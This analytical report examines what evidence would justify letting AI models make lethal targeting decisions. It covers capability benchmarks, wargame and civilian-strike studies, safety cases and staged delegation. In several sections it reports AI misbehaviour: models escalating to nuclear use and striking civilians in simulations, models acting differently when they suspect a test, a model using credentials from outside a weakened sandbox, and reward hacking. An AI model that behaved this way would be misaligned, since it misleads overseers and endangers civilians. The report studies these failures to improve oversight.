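The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's 50% time horizon. To calculate it, METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. It then has a model attempt each task six times and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the human time at which the curve predicts success half the time.

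Progress on this measure has been rapid. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, at about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that by November public models were reaching up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

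However, a system that succeeds half the time at a day-long programming job could still be far too unreliable to identify trucks, a task that takes a person seconds. METR found that the horizon of GPT-5, a 2025 model, fell from two hours and 17 minutes to 25 minutes when the required success rate rose from 50% to 80%, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). If the same curve held at higher success rates, the 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

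METR expects the horizon at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace. On the extrapolated curve, GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 280 times its 99% horizon. If that ratio held and the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, models would go from 50% to 99% success on tasks of two hours and 17 minutes in about two and a half years. This is a reason to keep testing new models, but a 1% failure rate is still far higher than a false engagement rate of one in 20,000.

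On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even six successes in six runs are weak evidence of reliability, because they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% on a given task.

The horizons are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent results, which lowered some of them by up to 20% (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated that a plausible systematic error in the human times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but hardly change the doubling time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian,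 2026) found that tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. The human time for a task is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty for a model in the range closest to targeting decisions.

METR's tasks are also cleaner than most real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% success, the METR-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios mean little because the comparison involves different kinds of task, but the gap is consistent with METR's own finding that agents do worse on messier work.

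METR's November update added tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress in programming may not carry over to judgments of proportionality, because developers can train a model on millions of programs that software can check, but no software can check whether the expected harm to a family was excessive.

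### Wargames and crisis decisions

Researchers have tested how models behave as national leaders or advisers in simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put the same model in charge of eight fictional countries for 14 turns and let each country choose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. They ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases some used nuclear weapons. The models included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, which are several generations old, and a version of GPT-4 without the training that makes a model follow instructions safely.

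Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed but differed on individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive. Direct comparisons with qualified people are rare, but this one covered strategy, not target identification.

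Aryan Shrivastava, Jessica Hullman and Max Lamparth tested whether five models of that period gave consistent advice in a military crisis. They asked each model for free-form recommendations and used software to score how much the answers differed in meaning. Every model was inconsistent, and some answers to the same question had almost nothing in common. For most models, rewording the question without changing its meaning could make the advice vary more than the randomness that developers build into a model's answers did, so removing that randomness would not make the advice dependable.

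Newer models behave differently, but not always more cautiously. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The simulation ranked actions on a scale where tactical nuclear use began at 450 and all-out nuclear war was 1,000. Every model threatened nuclear action, but actual use varied widely. Claude never went above 850. GPT-5.2 reached 1,000 twice, both times because a rule that simulated accidents raised its chosen action, from 725 in one case and 950 in the other. No model made even a symbolic concession when it was losing.

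The study also found that GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. Testing it only in open-ended games would have made it look much more cautious. The study's 21 games are too few to establish how often such behavior would occur, and a model may take risks in a game that it would avoid in a real crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends such tests to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

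These studies are good evidence that a model's conduct can change with the setting and the wording of the prompt. They provide little evidence about a weapon's error rate, because most of the choices they test have no agreed right answer and none requires the model to decide what a truck is carrying.

### Tests of targeting and legal judgment

Toby Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) used 90 simulated conflicts to measure how often GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose to strike civilian objects. All three did so. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The models also accepted more civilian casualties in later turns than in earlier ones, so a shorter test would have made them look more careful.

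In the same year, John Mavi and colleagues asked eight models to help with actions that plainly violated the law of war. Most refused, but their refusals varied in clarity and consistency. Openly unlawful requests are easier to judge than doubtful cases, such as that of a villager who drives supplies to a front line, and neither study measured how models compare with experienced military lawyers on doubtful cases.

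Developers have since replaced the models used in both studies. The gap between Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 suggests that a current model could do much better than either, but a new test would have to confirm this. Refusal results are especially likely to go out of date, because a supplier tuning a model for military use may train it to refuse less.

### Evaluation awareness

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and that this made its behaviour in real use harder to predict (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

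Models do not always say when they suspect they are being tested, so Anthropic also examined the activity inside the network. An AI judge scored each transcript from Anthropic's behavioural tests for evidence that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The judge found such evidence in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, as cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

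The same release reported that in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment for testing, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Better training may explain the whole improvement, or the newer model may have recognised more of the scenarios as tests. cheema mainly criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how much evaluation awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had already listed as a limitation that such awareness might be more common than the company believed.

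A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will seem safer than it is. Suppose a model breaks a rule of engagement in 1% of the cases it treats as real and never in the cases it recognises as tests. If it recognises 43% of the test cases, testers will measure a rate of 0.57%. If it recognises 99% of them, they will measure 0.01% and conclude that the model is a hundred times safer than it is. More trials would only make the wrong figure more precise, because every statistical bound assumes that the model behaves the same way in test cases and real ones.

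Evaluation awareness should matter less for perceptual errors than for behaviour that the model could change. A model that cannot distinguish a muddy farm truck from a military one will still be unable to if it detects signs of a test. But those signs could affect how carefully it checks old intelligence, whether it respects a restriction or whether it refuses an order. A model might obey in an exercise because it treats the exercise as a simulation, then refuse in a real battle, which is the failure the Pentagon feared.

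Anthropic's published principles encourage Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If testers could show that Claude does this, its awareness of being tested would no longer matter. They would need to compare the model's decisions in pairs of cases that differ only in how much they resemble a test.

### Contaminated tests and changing models

A model can also do well on a test because its training data included the answers, a problem researchers call contamination. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI measured its effect by writing new school mathematics problems to match those in a popular public test. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models at the time showed little or no drop.

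That result suggests that the best models' abilities are not just a product of contamination. But an error of eight points is very large when the required rate is one in 20,000, and a military cannot assume that its chosen model is among the unaffected ones. Kelly and colleagues reduced the risk of contamination by writing new questions and publishing only about a fifth of them.

Agents can also earn undeserved scores by satisfying the program that marks their work without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses software to find suspicious runs, then has several people check them. If testers counted only wrongful strikes, for example, a targeting agent might learn to score well by avoiding trucks that are hard to judge.

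A military unit may use a different version of a model from the one testers examined. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI offered under the same name. GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between the two versions, while some other abilities improved. A customer who had tested only the March version would not have known about these changes.

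Suppliers now often announce changes to their models, but the model that answers can depend on the request. When safety software blocks a request to Claude Fable, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers if the request is about cybersecurity, and Opus 5 answers if it is about biology. In early testing, the software blocked about 55% fewer requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. If a supplier handled requests about weapons in a similar way, a model that nobody had tested for that purpose could make some decisions in the field, and the share of decisions it made could change with each update.

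Even careful outside testing may cover an earlier version of a model than the one released. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, but METR's observations date from 23 September and are of an early snapshot. The difference may matter little for a general account of the model's abilities, but a weapons programme needs results for the exact version it fields.

### Public evidence and the requirements

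Models improved so fast in 2026 that many of these results describe outdated systems. Models now score highly on programming and mathematics tasks that they failed until recently, so poor scores in older wargames do not establish that current models would do badly. Armed forces and their suppliers may also have run classified targeting tests on newer models. Such tests could fill several of the gaps in the table, but only officials with access could judge whether they do.

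| Evidence required | Best public evidence | What it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| A low false engagement rate in each set of conditions and for each protected group | Tests of visual perception by Kelly and colleagues and in *HumanSightBench*, and benchmarks of overhead imagery | How many non-targets a weapon would attack |
| Performance at least as good as a human team on the same cases | Lamparth and colleagues' comparison with 214 experts | Identification of targets, and the performance of current models |
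| Consistent decisions | 80.5% to 92.4% for the five best models in Kelly and colleagues' exam | Failure rates much below 2%, and military cases |
| Calibrated confidence and a low rate of severe errors | The metrics in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* | Confidence and severity in decisions to use force |
| Good performance in unfamiliar conditions | Benchmarks with degraded and infrared images | Pictures from a war, with a representative mix of conditions |
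| Resistance to an adaptive adversary | Anthropic's tests with an automated attacker | Physical deception of the complete weapon |
| Sound legal judgment | Drinkall's simulations and Mavi and colleagues' refusal tests | Agreement with military lawyers on doubtful cases |
| The same behaviour in tests and in use | Anthropic's measurements of evaluation awareness | How far awareness changes the model's decisions |
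| Results for the version in the field | METR's tests of an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 | Differences between the snapshot and the final system, including its prompt and connected software |

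## Combining the evidence and delegating in stages

An official deciding whether to field a weapon may receive trial results, a red-team report, a legal review and a software analysis, each of which covers only part of the question. Safety engineers combine such material in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. One kind is the safety case, which British rules require.

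### Claims, evidence and defeaters

An assurance case begins with a top claim. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) gives a general version, that a system "operating within its defined scope" will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks. A weapons programme has to specify the scope and the unacceptable risks. For the drone that watches for ammunition trucks, the top claim might be that over desert roads in daylight it attacks no more than one civilian truck in 10,000. Engineers could support this with three sub-claims: that the test conditions matched those roads, that the drone stayed within the limit during the test, and that the version in the field is the one the testers examined. Each sub-claim needs evidence and an explanation of why the evidence supports it.

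A defeater is a doubt that could invalidate one of these steps. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, distinguishes challenges that rebut a claim from those that undercut it. Suppose the claim is that a drone is safe. It would be rebutted if the drone attacked three farm trucks out of 5,000 in an exercise. If engineers instead discovered that the test pictures were in the model's training data, the claim would be undercut, because the drone might still be safe but the test would no longer be evidence of it. Contaminated tests, distribution shift and evaluation awareness all undercut a case, so more trials of the same kind cannot resolve these doubts.

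*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, such as that a system's behaviour is repeatable and that old results stay valid. AI agents weaken all eight. The researchers concluded that the public record does not support broad claims about how a whole system will behave, but that engineers could still support narrow claims about a bounded mission if the necessary methods mature. They based these conclusions on descriptions of methods and systems and did not test a weapon.

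Doubts also accumulate. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied a fragment of a safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component:

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

Adding the doubts about each of the seven components gives nearly the same answer (7 × 0.7% = 4.9%) without requiring the components to be independent. If they were independent and confidence in each were only 95%, confidence in the conclusion would be about 70%.

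This affects how much testing a weapon needs. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.3% increases the number of failure-free trials needed from about 3/p to 5/p, where p is the failure rate to rule out. The system over a cleared sea area would need about 18,100 trials instead of 10,900. This is only a rough guide, because a confidence level from a trial is not the same as a degree of belief.

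### The risk of confirmation bias

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Other industries followed, some after disasters such as the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. According to Hawkins, he found the actual one full of errors and "virtually worthless as a safety tool", because the people who wrote it had assumed that the aircraft was safe and treated the case as paperwork. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, argues that the format encourages this, because people whose job is to argue that a system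 is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk, but reject the objection that developers write the cases only once a system is finished.

Companies have begun to write such cases for frontier AI. In one, Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company reasoned that a model would need both situational awareness and stealth skills equal to the best humans' to cause such harm, and tests indicated that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

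*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises the case's clarity but disputes the first branch. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes, both without any stealth. The reviewers also found that the case does not define severe harm or justify a period for which it would stay valid.

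A weapons programme could make the same mistake. Its engineers might argue that wrongful strikes happen only when an object is misidentified, then show with careful tests that the model rarely misidentifies vehicles. But the 2021 Kabul strike was wrongful even though the operators had identified the car correctly.

Feakins and colleagues criticise frontier AI safety cases for concentrating on whether a finished model passes its tests. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that testing is only one step. A military that buys a commercial foundation model can hardly take this approach, since it had no part in the model's development. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that frontier developers do not currently give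 customers a safety case for the model as a component, so the military cannot rely on one from its supplier either.

To counter confirmation bias, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, requires engineers to search systematically for defeaters and record how they answered each one. It also has them consider a counter-case, which is an assurance case for the opposite of the top claim. For the truck drone, a separate team would try to build the most convincing argument that the drone will attack civilians too often. If that team succeeds, the programme will have found a problem before deploying the drone.

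### What made existing automatic defences acceptable

For decades, armed forces have let machines fire without a person approving each shot. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2017) counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defence systems.

The Phalanx gun, which entered service on US Navy ships in 1980, is a typical example. Its radar measures each object's path and speed, and the gun engages only objects on a collision course with the ship whose speed falls between preset limits. *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (National Research Council, 2001) gives the gun's range as five kilometres down to 300 metres. A missile at 300 metres per second crosses that distance in about 16 seconds, which leaves little time for a person to examine each target. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025),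 the Navy's own account, also justifies the automation by human reaction times.

Permission to operate automatically can be narrow. The Aegis combat system also has offensive uses, but according to SIPRI, its full automatic mode is reserved for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. On land, a version of Phalanx protects bases against rockets and mortar shells. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* describes how sensors detect the shell, alarms warn soldiers to take cover, and software predicts the flight path and ranks the targets.

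These systems share several features that limit the harm a mistake can cause. They fire at military equipment, such as missiles, shells and attacking aircraft, not at individual people. Each engagement lasts seconds and takes place close to whatever the system defends. A commander switches the system on, and an operator can abort. SIPRI adds that crews generally load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft to give the system zones where it can fire safely. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group that wants stricter rules for autonomous weapons, similarly writes in *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* that most existing systems are defensive, and that many stay in one place beside their operator and have fixed target profiles.

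There is much less precedent for automatic weapons against people. SIPRI found only three models of robotic sentry gun, from two producing countries.

Even the defensive record does not prove that supervision works, as the Vincennes and Patriot cases showed. The Phalanx record also does not carry over to a foundation model, because Phalanx's limits are numbers that a tester can read and check. A programme that relies on this precedent should therefore keep such limits and add the model to them.

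### Two cases side by side

Small attack drones require a better test than speed. They fly slowly, so any speed range wide enough to include them also includes birds and light aircraft. Suppose a ship's defence system finds objects by radar and a model examines each one through an infrared camera. The gun fires only if the object satisfies simple rules about speed, height, course and identification signals, and the model also classifies it as an attack drone.

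The model can then only withhold fire that the rules would have allowed, so it cannot add wrongful engagements, but it can cause the ship to miss a drone. Testers therefore also have to set a limit for missed drones, perhaps one in 100. Showing that the model meets that limit takes 299 trials without a miss in each set of conditions.

The rules also reduce the amount of testing the model needs. If they reliably block 99% of non-targets, the system meets its limit of one in 3,650 even if the model errs on about one in 37 of the rest. Testers could demonstrate that error rate with 108 failure-free trials. However, the trials would have to use cases that get past the rules, such as a helicopter with a dead transponder flying straight at the ship, and testers would need separate evidence for the 99%. A cautious programme would still run the full 10,900 trials on the complete system.

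In the second case, a foundation model uses video, intercepted messages and intelligence reports to decide which people in a city to attack. If it sees 9,950 civilians a day, showing that it meets a limit of one wrongful strike a year again requires about 10.9 million failure-free trials, each with a person whose true status the testers know. If 100 role players each acted out ten scenes a day, the trials would take 30 years, and they would be far from independent because they would reuse the same 100 people.

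*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) recommends that a case cover fallback modes as well as normal operation, and that tests show the AI is independent of the safety system. The table includes both.

| Part of the case | Drones over a cleared sea area | People in a city |
|---|---|---|
| Operational domain | A marked area, two hours at a time, in tested weather, after patrols have cleared it | Streets, crowds, dialects, clothing and tactics that change from day to day |
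| False engagement limit | 1 in 3,650 | 1 in 3.6 million, with separate limits for children, medics, the wounded and people surrendering |
| Failure-free trials | About 10,900 | About 10.9 million, plus those for each protected group |
| Adversarial evidence | A red team with the model's weights tries decoys, bird-shaped drones and unusual flight paths | A red team disguises fighters, makes civilians look like fighters and plants false reports |
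| Monitor | Rules on position, time, speed, height and identification signals | Rules on position, time, protected sites and number of strikes |
| Fallback | The crew takes over with the ship's older weapons | Hold fire and ask a person |

Today's methods can establish most of the sub-claims for the sea system. Engineers can verify the software for time, area and speed by conventional means. The trials are affordable, and a navy that runs the model on its own computers can prove that nobody has changed it. Resistance to an adaptive adversary is harder to establish, since a red team can report only how much effort it took to defeat the system. The sub-claim that the area is clear of civilians doesn't depend on the model. A commander has to establish it again before each activation, and a fishing boat that failed to leave would make it false. A programme could therefore build the case with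 a reasonable amount of work, but no public evidence shows that anyone has done so for a foundation model.

For the city system, engineers could support the sub-claims about time, area, record keeping and the number of strikes. Meeting these would limit the damage from a faulty model, but would not show that the model attacks the right people. To support the claim that it distinguishes fighters from civilians, engineers would need trials they don't have and a stable domain in which to run them. They also couldn't support a claim about proportionality, because there is no agreed way to measure it. Holding fire is a safe fallback for civilians only if the model can detect when its classifications are unreliable.

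### Five stages of authority

Even a good case for the sea system depends on predictions about how it will behave in service. A navy can check those predictions while people still make the decisions, and hand over authority as the evidence accumulates.

The process begins with offline tests on recorded and staged cases. During silent running, the model processes live data while a crew works without seeing its output. In the advice stage, the crew sees the model's recommendations and makes the decisions. Under supervised engagement, the system fires unless an operator stops it. Wider authority could then cover longer activations, more ships or new kinds of weather. The thresholds below are examples, and officials would have to set the real ones before each stage begins.

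| Stage | Conditions for entry | Reasons to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | A declared domain, a frozen version, and cases the developer has never seen | More errors than the plan allows, or an unexplained error involving a protected group |
| Silent running | The system meets its limits for wrongful engagements and missed drones, and the red team has reported | Errors or unfamiliar conditions are clearly more common than the tests predicted |
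| Advice | The model's silent decisions meet the limits wherever assessors know the truth | Crews accept more than one in ten pieces of deliberately wrong advice |
| Supervised engagement | The model's own recommendations meet the limits, supervisors stop at least 95% of planted errors in time, and senior officials approve | An unintended engagement, loss of the control link, or supervisors who fall below 95% |
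| Wider authority | A full deployment without an unexplained error, and new tests of the condition that will change | The same events, or the end of the approval period |

Silent running at sea can produce useful data on non-targets fairly quickly. A ship that meets ten non-targets a day needs three years to meet 10,900, but 20 such ships need only about 55 days, provided their encounters are varied. Real attacks are rare, so those 55 days may provide almost no evidence about missed drones, and testers would still have to stage attacks.

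The engagement log from the advice stage can understate the model's errors, because operators reject some of its wrong recommendations. If the model recommends ten wrongful engagements and operators reject nine, the log contains only one error. Supervisors who have seconds to intervene would probably stop fewer than nine. The decision to move to supervised engagement should therefore depend on all the model's recommendations, including those operators rejected. Exercises with planted errors should separately measure the share that supervisors stop. Supervisors would have to stop 59 planted errors in a row to show a success rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence.

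A rising approval rate doesn't by itself show that a system has become more reliable. Richard and colleagues point out that operators approve more often both when a system improves and when they stop checking. They recommend recording each rejection and the reason for it.

Stop criteria also have to be calculated, because even a system that meets its limit will occasionally have an accident. If the true rate is one wrongful engagement a year, the chance of at least one in a given month is 8%, and the chance of two or more is about 0.3%. One event is a reason to suspend firing authority and investigate, while two in a month are strong evidence that the original case for delegation was wrong. Officials may still decide to withdraw authority after a single event if the system shot down an airliner.

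The city system could enter the advice stage in a limited role, for example by objecting when a proposed target appears on a list of protected sites, but it could not meet the conditions for supervised engagement. The Pentagon is already moving towards using AI for advice on a large scale. According to Richard and colleagues, in June 2026 it announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that will scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options, and promised rigorous testing and oversight. The announcement makes it more urgent to measure how often officers reject bad options.

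### What silent running cannot show

Silent running produces much weaker evidence on land, because nobody learns the truth about most targets. *The Selective Labels Problem* describes this difficulty in the courts. Researchers comparing an algorithm with judges can observe whether a defendant returns to court only if the judge granted bail, and these defendants are not a random sample.

In war, the decision to strike plays the role of the judge's decision, because it determines which cases investigators can check. Suppose operators strike 40 trucks in a month and the model would have struck 50, including 30 of the same ones. Investigators can examine those 30, but not the model's other 20, which drove away. If 29 of the 30 were carrying ammunition, the model's precision seems to be 97%. But its precision across all 50 could be anywhere from 58% (29 out of 50) to 98% (49 out of 50), depending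 on what the other 20 were carrying. Those 20 are also likely to be the harder cases, because experienced operators looked at them and chose not to fire.

Investigators may also misjudge the strikes they examine, since armed forces can undercount civilian deaths, as Khan and Gopal found in Iraq. If three of the 30 agreed strikes were wrongful and investigators discovered only one, the model's precision would lie between 54% and 94%. A model trained to agree with such records would learn to repeat the errors investigators missed.

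A military could reduce the problem by using a second drone to follow a random sample of the 20 trucks that operators spared. Tracking them until they unload is expensive, and some will disappear into garages, but even ten known outcomes would narrow the range considerably. Testers can also send their own trucks, whose cargo they know, through the area under surveillance.

Other limits would remain even with perfect information about every truck. An enemy has no reason to adapt to a model that never fires, so silent running cannot show how well the model would cope once it starts firing and the enemy adapts. If a crew member steers the drone towards suspicious vehicles, the record only shows how the model performs when a person directs the search, and it may do worse when it controls the camera itself.

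### Change control and withdrawal of authority

All of this evidence applies to one configuration, so the whole approved system has to stay fixed, including its prompt and firing threshold. Many AI agents keep a memory of earlier work, and Richard and colleagues warn that such an agent can behave differently from one week to the next even if nobody has updated it. Resetting a weapon's memory to the same state before each mission could prevent this, but the weapon would lose what it learned on the previous mission.

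If the system must keep some memory, engineers can preserve an exact, frozen copy of the certified version and run the copy and the deployed system on the same sample of live data. Suppose two runs of the certified version normally disagree on 1% of cases. In a weekly sample of 1,000 cases, engineers would expect about ten disagreements, with a standard deviation of about three, so twenty would be a clear warning. The copy has to stay fixed because a baseline that updates itself can deteriorate slowly along with the system, leaving the decline undetected.

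Comparing a system with its twin detects changes in the system but not in the world, since both copies may make the same mistake in the first snow of winter. Monitors therefore also have to track the share of pictures outside the tested conditions, the proportion of military vehicles, and how often the model declines to decide. Richard and colleagues regard choosing the right threshold for revalidation or withdrawal as an unsolved problem. Until researchers have better methods, the safest course is to set thresholds low and accept some unnecessary interruptions.

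A programme can list the changes that always trigger new tests, such as new weights, a new prompt, another sensor, a different area or a newly observed enemy tactic. For each change, the assurance case shows which evidence is affected. A new camera invalidates the image trials but not the proof that the software enforces the area boundary, so engineers do not have to repeat everything.

This conflicts with the Pentagon's current emphasis on speed. Under the AI strategy of January 2026, the department should be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Eight days of staged encounters at sea would fit into that period, but 55 days of silent running would not, even without counting the time for legal review and red-teaming. The department could satisfy both aims by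 putting each new model into offline tests and silent running within 30 days, while the older version keeps its authority to fire. If it also replaced the firing version within 30 days, the evidence would always be about a model no longer in use.

Approvals should also expire unless someone justifies renewing them. A commander or safety officer needs the power to suspend the system immediately, without first proving that it is faulty. For suspension to be realistic, the crew has to keep practising with the older weapons. If they can no longer defend the ship without the model, they will keep using it even after a wrongful engagement.

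### What S. 4656 would require developers to report

The developer of a model may discover a fault before the military does, perhaps because another customer encountered it. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, or S. 4656, would require the developer to tell the Pentagon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the bill on 2 June. Like the HALO Act, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

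Companies that supply frontier models would have to report previously undisclosed "materially concerning model behavior" within seven days of discovering it. The bill's examples include deception, evasion of safeguards, unauthorised autonomous action and sharply increased ability to carry out cyberattacks. The same deadline would apply to newly discovered backdoors. Companies would have 72 hours to report stolen model weights, poisoned training data or a model's attempt to copy its own weights out of the company. The Pentagon would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees.

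These duties would help with several defeaters in an assurance case, especially poisoning and behaviour that differs between tests and use. They fit ordinary unreliability less well. If a developer found that an update had made its model worse at telling farm trucks from military ones, none of the listed examples would clearly apply. The general clause covers other behaviour that poses a significant risk to national security or to the department's "operations, personnel, or systems", but it does not mention civilians. The Secretary of Defense could close this gap by including a rise in misidentification as an example in the guidance the bill requires.

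The bill requires companies to report what they discover but not to look for it. Its reporting section does not require a model to be suspended while the Pentagon investigates. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is not on the section's list of offices that must receive a report, although the Secretary can add others.

S. 4656 makes nearly the same distinction as the two worked cases. It would ban autonomous weapons with a few exceptions. One exception covers supervised systems that target equipment to defend a crewed ship or staffed base against sudden or massed attacks. The Secretary would have to certify the testing, the limits on time and area, and the operators' ability to intervene, and list any substantial changes since the previous certification. The sea system could qualify for this exception, but the city system would need a joint resolution of Congress that named it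 and its mission, and that permission would expire after three years. The bill would also require continuous monitoring and detailed logs for AI that supports lethal targeting decisions, so it would cover the advice stage too.

### Who should judge the case

Under current rules, senior Pentagon officials approve autonomous weapons. They are well placed to do this because they have access to classified test results, know what troops need, and can be held to account for the outcome. Outsiders may also overlook the danger of leaving a ship undefended. But the same officials are responsible for delivering weapons quickly, and the engineers who advise them have often spent years on the programme.

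The review of Google DeepMind's case suggests that independent assessors can find weaknesses in a developer's argument. Six people spent about one day a week on it for three months, roughly four months of work for one person, and found a questionable premise at the centre of the argument. A weapons programme could easily afford that. But as outsiders, the reviewers had little contact with the company and could not tell which parts of Google would use the model or whether the case had influenced the decision to deploy it. Assessors of a weapon would need the weights, the raw test data, the incident logs and the security clearances to read them, as well as a budget that the programme manager does not control.

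Richard and colleagues separate evaluating the evidence from deciding whether to field a weapon, which also depends on military need, cost and time. The assessors could judge whether the evidence supports the stated error rate, and the official could decide whether that rate is acceptable. If the official fielded the weapon over their objection, a written explanation to Congress would show who had accepted the risk. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation already reports to Congress and could act as the assessor, but would need more staff than the office has had since the cuts of 2025.

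An independent review is of little use if the official who receives it does not understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn that time pressure and AI-written documents can produce a convincing safety case that nobody really understands. They propose that decision-makers show they understand the case by explaining it, reasoning from it, predicting what the system will do, challenging the argument and revising their view when the facts change. They have designed such tests but have not yet tried them on anyone. For the sea system, an assessor might ask the approving official what the gun will do if a damaged friendly helicopter returns without a working transponder, then run that scenario on the test range and compare the result with the answer.
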